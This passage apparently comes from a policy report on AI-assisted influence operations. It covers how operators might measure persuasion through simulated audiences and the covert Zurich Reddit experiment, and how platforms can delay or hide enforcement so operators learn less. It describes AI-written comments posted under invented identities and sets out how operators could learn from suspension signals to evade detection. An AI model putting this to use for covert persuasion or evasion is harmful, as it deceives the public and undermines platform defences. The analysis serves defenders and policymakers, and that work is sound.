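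The participants' patience is the hardest part of a study to reproduce outside it. The 2025 paper notes that the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best may also be the hardest to get people to hold voluntarily. An operator could train a model that is very persuasive in such conversations and then find that people don't want to have them.

### Simulated audiences

An operation could measure persuasion on simulated people, which it can test repeatedly without paying them. IO Factory, the artificial social platform introduced at the start, shows how this might work and how little the resulting score might mean.

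A campaign in IO Factory goes through ten phases, from studying the population and designing messages to posting, amplifying, adapting and evaluating. At each step, the agents that Olejnik and colleagues select see a limited part of the platform and choose one action. If a simulated civilian encounters a relevant post, a judge model rates it, and a formula sets how far the civilian's attitude moves on a scale from 0 to 10:

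change = persuasiveness × trust in source × civilian's weight × repetition × update rate × direction × judge's confidence

- Persuasiveness, direction and confidence come from the judge model.
- Trust in the source and the civilian's weight depend on the individual civilian.
- Repetition shrinks the effect each time the civilian sees the same post again.
- The update rate sets how fast a particular attitude can change.

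If persuasiveness is 0.6, trust is 0.5, the update rate is 0.1, confidence is 0.8 and the other factors are 1, the attitude moves by 0.024 points. If repetition halves the effect, the second viewing adds 0.012. In the adaptation phase, the manager can respond to these shifts by revising the operators' instructions or sending the campaign back to an earlier phase.

The main runs had 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators, and the researchers repeated each comparison 13 times. The campaigns raised trust in Russia by 0.130 points and support for eating insects by 0.132, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336. These shifts are small given that the simulation had one operator for every ten civilians and about half the civilians interacted with an operator's account.

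These results are not estimates of real persuasion, because the same model, Gemma 4 31B, wrote the posts and judged how persuasive they were. An agent that raised its score might only have learned what Gemma rates highly. The runs also can't show how much the manager's access to attitudes helped, because the researchers compared these campaigns only with no campaign, not with campaigns whose manager couldn't see attitudes.

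Engagement can be a misleading measure of persuasion. The campaigns about Russia and eating insects changed attitudes by almost the same amount, but 2.9 percent of civilians' posts were about Russia and only 1.0 percent were about eating insects. An operator who judged success by how much people talked about each topic would have thought the campaign about Russia was nearly three times as effective.

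Simulated audiences become more useful when someone checks them against real people. The reward model in the 2025 persuasion study is in effect a simulated reader trained on human responses, and its choices persuaded real participants. El and Zou's simulated readers also predicted quite well how often people would prefer one product description to another. An operator still needs human data to know whether a simulation works for its own audience and topic, so simulation can reduce the cost of surveys and conversations but can't replace them entirely.

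### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people award a delta to a reply that makes them reconsider. The experiment produced both kinds of feedback, because people announced when they had changed their minds and Reddit restricted some of the accounts.

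*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft of the results, describes three kinds of reply, which the researchers assigned to posts at random. For generic replies, the AI models received only the post. For personalised ones, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's earlier posts. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The system drafted 16 replies to each post, and a judge model picked one through a knockout tournament.

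| Type of reply | Share that won a delta | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Trained on past winners | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The AI's lead over humans is large, but the comparison favors the AI. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but counted only the 478 that were not later deleted. If people who hadn't changed their minds were more likely to delete their posts, the success rates are too high. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8 percent, though some posts must have received several comments. The accounts also invented personal histories. One claimed to be a male rape survivor and another a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, so some readers may have responded to experiences that never happened. A covert operator would be willing to lie in the same way, but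 the lies make the deltas a weaker measure of the quality of the AI's arguments.

The model trained on past winners did worst of the three, much as imitation failed in the 2025 persuasion study. But the researchers built that model from GPT-4o alone, while the other replies came from a mixture of three models, so the training may not explain its poor result.

Reddit's automated system "shadowbanned" 21 of the experiment's 34 accounts as possible spam, hiding their posts from other people. The forum's moderators later listed 13 accounts as still active, which matches the number remaining. The researchers knew which accounts they had lost, because they gave the moderators a list.

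In this case, persuasion was the better signal to learn from. By the formula used earlier for suspensions, telling a 9 percent delta rate from a 17 percent one takes about 274 posts per group. The researchers collected 478 usable posts in four months, an average of about 160 for each kind of reply, which is more than half the number needed. Their 34 accounts were far too few to compare two ways of avoiding suspension, which took 385 accounts per group in the earlier example. The argument about AI-run operations implies the opposite result, but here each account could collect many deltas, while Reddit could restrict it only once.

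The two signals can also interfere with each other. If Reddit hides a comment, nobody can award it a delta, and the comment looks like one that failed to convince. The draft doesn't mention the restrictions or how the researchers handled hidden comments. An AI agent that didn't notice the restriction might abandon a good argument because nobody had seen it.

### The objections, and what happened to the results

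The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum in April. In their post, which the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces, the moderators object that the researchers experimented on people without their consent, broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI, and collected personal details to target people. They also accuse the researchers of switching from the "values based arguments" that the university's ethics commission had authorised to personalised ones without consulting the commission.

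The researchers replied that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. A researcher had checked each comment for harmful content. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone.

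Retraction Watch later learned that the ethics committee had made recommendations that the researchers did not follow. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, but it defended publication because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important. The researchers then apologised, said they would not publish, and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Reddit banned all the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, told users that the company was preparing "formal legal demands" (404 Media published his statement).

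Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell University, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if people no longer trusted that they were talking to humans. An operator would also suffer if users stopped awarding deltas because they suspected bots, since it would lose one of the few places online where persuasion is visible.

### Who could afford to measure persuasion

The cheapest of these sources is a forum like r/ChangeMyView, where even someone working alone could read years of deltas for free. But lessons from people who have asked for opposing arguments may not help an operator who wants to influence people scrolling through Facebook.

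Simulated readers require only computing time, so an operator who already runs AI agents could add them easily. Someone like the operator in Bangladesh, who worked alone and rotated through Claude accounts to get around usage limits, might manage a few dozen simulated readers but not a platform of 10,000. A small operator would also have trouble checking whether the simulated readers resembled real people in Bangladesh.

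Most commercial operators could afford to survey a few thousand people. The Istanbul firm with a thousand fake accounts could probably pay for the $5,750 test if it could find suitable respondents in Malaysia. Training a reward model on tens of thousands of conversations would suit a government or a large contractor, which could spread the cost over many campaigns. Such an operator could improve at persuasion and evasion at the same time.

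Besides spending money, a firm that measures persuasion risks finding out that its work persuades no one. The Social Design Agency could surely have afforded a small survey experiment. But its client, the Kremlin, already seemed impressed by press coverage and election results, and a careful test might have given it a reason to stop paying.

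## How platforms can delay, blur or withhold the signal

A platform decides when to remove an account, whether to remove others with it and how much to explain, so it can make learning from suspensions slower or harder for an operator. This often harms other people, who go on seeing the operation's posts or find that the platform has restricted their own accounts without saying why.

Facebook was already thinking about enforcement this way in 2011, when Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System*, described its defences against phishing, spam and fake accounts. They divide the contest with an attacker into four phases:

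- Attack: the platform has not yet noticed the attacker.
- Detect: the platform has noticed and is preparing a response.
- Defence: the response is working, but the attacker doesn't know it.
- Mutate: the attacker has noticed and is looking for a way around the response.

Facebook tried to shorten the Attack and Detect phases and lengthen Defence and Mutate. To prolong Defence, it hid some of its responses from attackers. For example, a suspected phisher could still see their own messages, but the intended victims could not. To prolong Mutate, it based detection on things that were hard to change, so that attackers would need longer to adapt even after they knew what had gone wrong.

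The aim was to stop an attack immediately while delaying the attacker's discovery that it had been stopped. The paper doesn't report how long attackers remained unaware. Phishers probably notice fairly soon, because they expect stolen passwords and stop getting them. An influence operator who never sees whether posts persuade anyone might take longer.

### Delayed and grouped removal

If a platform suspends an account an hour after a post, the operator has some reason to blame that post. If the platform waits two weeks, the account may have posted hundreds more times, making it harder to tell which post led to the suspension. Online game makers do something similar when they ban cheaters in large batches, known as ban waves.

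However, delaying suspensions can add more views than it prevents. In the earlier example, 1,000 accounts each get 50 genuine views a day. Suppose the platform suspends half of the remaining accounts each week, so the average account lasts two weeks. From prompt suspensions, the operator might learn a practice that lowers the weekly rate to 40 percent. The average account would then last two and a half weeks, and the extra 3.5 days would add 175,000 views across the 1,000 accounts. If the platform instead delayed every removal by two weeks to keep the operator from learning this, the accounts would get another 700,000 views.

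In this example, the operator gains four times as many views from the delay as it would have gained from the lesson. To break even, the delay would have to stop the operator from learning how to cut the weekly suspension rate from 50 to 25 percent. An operator might learn several lessons in a row, which would make delay more worthwhile. But delay may only postpone the learning, because the operator still gets the results eventually.

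Delay makes more sense for accounts that hardly anyone sees. Most of the 575,000 mass-produced accounts that Meta acted against in Pakistan were dormant, so leaving them up for another two weeks would have exposed few people to their content. Stein and colleagues say Facebook could delay or batch some responses, but many had to be immediate, partly because people read chat messages as they arrive.

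Grouped removal also leaves accounts active for longer, by about two weeks on average if a platform waits until the last day of each month to remove everything it has found. The operator can't tell whether the platform detected a given account on the 2nd or the 30th, but can still see which accounts survived. An operator who ran two halves of an operation differently could therefore still compare how many accounts survived in each, only later. Removing whole networks together hides more, because linked suspensions give the operator less evidence than separate ones.

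A platform could also spare some accounts at random. Facebook's system did this on a small scale to check its own rules, withholding the response from a minority of the users a rule had flagged. Suppose a platform spared a fifth of the fake accounts it detected. An operator comparing two practices with suspension rates of 50 and 40 percent would then see rates of 40 and 32 percent. By the formula used earlier, the operator would need 561 accounts per group instead of 385 to detect the difference. That obstacle is small compared with the harm of leaving a fifth of detected accounts online.

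### Reach limits without notice

By secretly limiting an account's reach, a platform can protect users immediately without alerting the operator. This can also mislead an operator who learns from which accounts survive. For example, an AI agent that copied its longest-lasting accounts might copy ones that nobody could see.

Operators may still notice the drop in views. Suppose an account averages 50 views a day with a standard deviation of 50, and a hidden limit halves both figures. At the same statistical standards as before, the operator would need about 40 days of data before the limit and 40 after it to detect the change. If the platform limited 100 such accounts on the same day, their combined views could reveal it within a day, unless a slow news day had affected them all. A stricter limit would protect users better but be easier for operators to notice.

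Leerssen (2024) points out in *The DSA's first shadow banning case* that users can fairly easily show that a platform has removed their account from search, but find it much harder to show that the platform recommends their posts less often.

Honest users find it harder to work out what has happened, because most have only one account and nothing to compare it with. In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic with more than 20,000 followers on X, criticised an EU proposal to scan private messages for child abuse material. X's automated system wrongly flagged his post as a possible breach of its child abuse rules and hid his account from search. Mekić found out from other users. A month after he asked X about it, the company sent him a general description of its policy, and its lawyers confirmed the restriction only in January 2024. X says it notified him several times, according to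 Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024).

Platforms make many moderation mistakes. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms have reversed 30 percent of them. People probably appeal when they think they have a good case, so the error rate for all decisions is likely to be lower, although users can't appeal restrictions they don't know about.

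### The duty to give reasons

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act limits how much a platform can hide. Article 17 requires the platform to give users a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their posts or suspends their accounts. The statement is due by the date the restriction begins, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. It must give the type of restriction, the facts behind it, the rule or law the platform relied on, and whether the decision was automated.

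Mekić sued X, and in July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had broken Article 17 by hiding his account without explanation. X argued that having to explain such measures was disproportionate, but the court found no general exception in the Act on that ground. Mekić received $1.87, the share of his subscription fee for the time his account was restricted.

Techdirt objects that telling trolls about a hidden restriction defeats its purpose. Leerssen accepts that explanations could help spammers and criminals but does not consider this urgent while platforms still explain far too little.

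Under the Act's narrow exceptions, a platform need not give reasons if it has no contact details for the user, if an authority ordered it to act against illegal content, or if the material is "deceptive high-volume commercial content". The last exception covers mass-produced adverts but not a fake citizen arguing about Ukraine, because that account isn't selling anything. Leerssen suggests that judges might someday read this exception more broadly. The duty protects users in the EU, so an operator elsewhere may have no right to an explanation, though a platform can't always tell where an account holder is.

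Under Article 17, delaying an account's removal seems legally safer than secretly limiting its reach, because a platform that has detected an account but not yet restricted it has no restriction to explain. But the largest platforms must also reduce risks to elections and public debate (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and a long delay might conflict with that duty.

A separate case raised the question of how much an operator could learn from such explanations. In it, Mekić used data protection law to demand X's internal notes on his account. An expert opinion by Irion, Leerssen and Metikos, in *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG*, argued that the notes record what X did but not how its systems reached the decision. Detection is also complex and changes often, and people running fake accounts are unlikely to prove their identity to request their files.

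The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the unredacted notes and mostly ruled against X in 2026. But it let X withhold the exact times of automated actions, because knowing how fast the systems respond could help people who run bots. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), X had to give only the day. This compromise is useful because if an account posts 20 times a day, an exact time might point to one post, while a date leaves all 20 as possible causes. A user who wants to contest a restriction rarely needs to know the minute it began.

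Many of the measures that platforms have to explain concern accounts like those in influence operations. Irion and colleagues cite figures from X showing that it took about 4.5 million measures under its own rules in the Netherlands from October 2024 to March 2025. About 97 percent were for platform manipulation and spam, although the exception for commercial content may cover many of these.

EU-wide enforcement of the Digital Services Act has not yet settled how far platforms can hide restrictions. The European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land (2026) reports that it fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for other breaches of the Act. The Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta does not let Facebook and Instagram users effectively challenge moderation decisions. Peers notes that it is not yet clear from EU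 case law whether individuals can enforce the Act in court, as Mekić did in Amsterdam. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, which had hidden the posts of 21 accounts in the Zurich experiment, to the list of very large platforms it supervises directly.

### What public reports give away

Operators can learn much more from a published report than from a suspension notice. They can compare the accounts it lists with their own records to see which ones the company missed. Stanford researchers had to search for accounts missing from Meta's 2023 list of covert accounts on X, but the operators would already have known of any.

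If the report explained how investigators found the accounts, it would also help solve the operator's credit assignment problem.

But other defenders need this information too. Reddit and X removed accounts that Meta had named, though X did so slowly. The networks stayed on X in the meantime, which suggests that operators don't always heed a public warning.

Companies can reduce the risk by publishing who ran an operation, which accounts it used and whom it reached, while leaving out how they detected it. They can also wait until the information is out of date. Stein and colleagues illustrate their four phases with a phishing attack from several years earlier, which Facebook had already defeated, so they could explain how the defence worked while giving attackers little they could use.

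When a platform leaves out the evidence, outsiders have to take its findings on trust. Stanford's researchers thought that X might have been unable to confirm Meta's findings, and a list of accounts without evidence makes such failures more likely. Companies can share the evidence privately with one another and with trusted researchers, but the arrangements for doing this have weakened since 2023.

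The Social Design Agency boasted to its client about being exposed. For operators like this, exposure is itself a reward, and platforms would not remove it by withholding technical details. They could reduce it by stating plainly in their reports how few real people the operation reached.

### The case for removing accounts quickly

Stein and colleagues argue that catching a fake account early reduces its lifetime value, and so the amount an attacker can sensibly spend on it. The loss is largest for accounts that would have built an audience. In the earlier example, an account whose daily views rise by 10 each day gets 550 views if the platform removes it after 10 days, and 3,000 if the platform waits another two weeks.

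Acting quickly can also harm fewer honest users, even with a higher rate of false alarms. Stein and colleagues prefer a 2 percent false-alarm rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, to a 1 percent rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. If those rates are applied to the affected users, they would mean 20 mistakes today or 1,000 tomorrow.

Operators can replace basic accounts cheaply, which weakens quick removal. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science* by researchers at the University of Cambridge, tracked one part of the cost, the price of getting past a platform's text-message check. Vendors sell these verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University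 of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The university attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM card costs and photo ID rules.

Prices also vary by platform. The global average was about 10 cents for X and Instagram and 11 cents for TikTok, but 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Some purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider's service worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent.

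Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial", The Jerusalem Post reports. That is true of a single account, but the cost of reaching people also depends on how long the account lasts. The table applies the American and Japanese prices to the growing account.

| Account removed after | Genuine views | Verification cost per 1,000 views, US | Verification cost per 1,000 views, Japan |
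|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | $26.00 | $493.00 |
| 10 days | 550 | $0.47 | $8.96 |
| 40 days | 8,200 | $0.03 | $0.60 |

The view counts are invented, and the costs leave out the work of running the accounts. With these figures, removing an account after one day instead of ten makes each view about 55 times as expensive, even though the price of a verification stays the same. An operator who gets quick feedback from suspensions may therefore be worse off than one who gets slow feedback but keeps the audience.

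Higher verification prices would also make it more expensive for an operator to learn from suspensions. Verifying the 770 accounts needed for the test of two practices described earlier would cost about $200 at the American price and $3,800 at the Japanese price. The platform could then remove accounts promptly and tell honest users why theirs were removed.

National rules can raise prices only where operators have to buy locally. The Cambridge researchers found that verification prices rose by an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Accounts on those apps are tied to visible phone numbers, so a foreign number can expose an operator. They found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram, where someone can register an account in one country and use it to post about another. In April 2025 the United Kingdom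 became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards used in this trade. The Cambridge team says its index can track the law's effect once it is in force.
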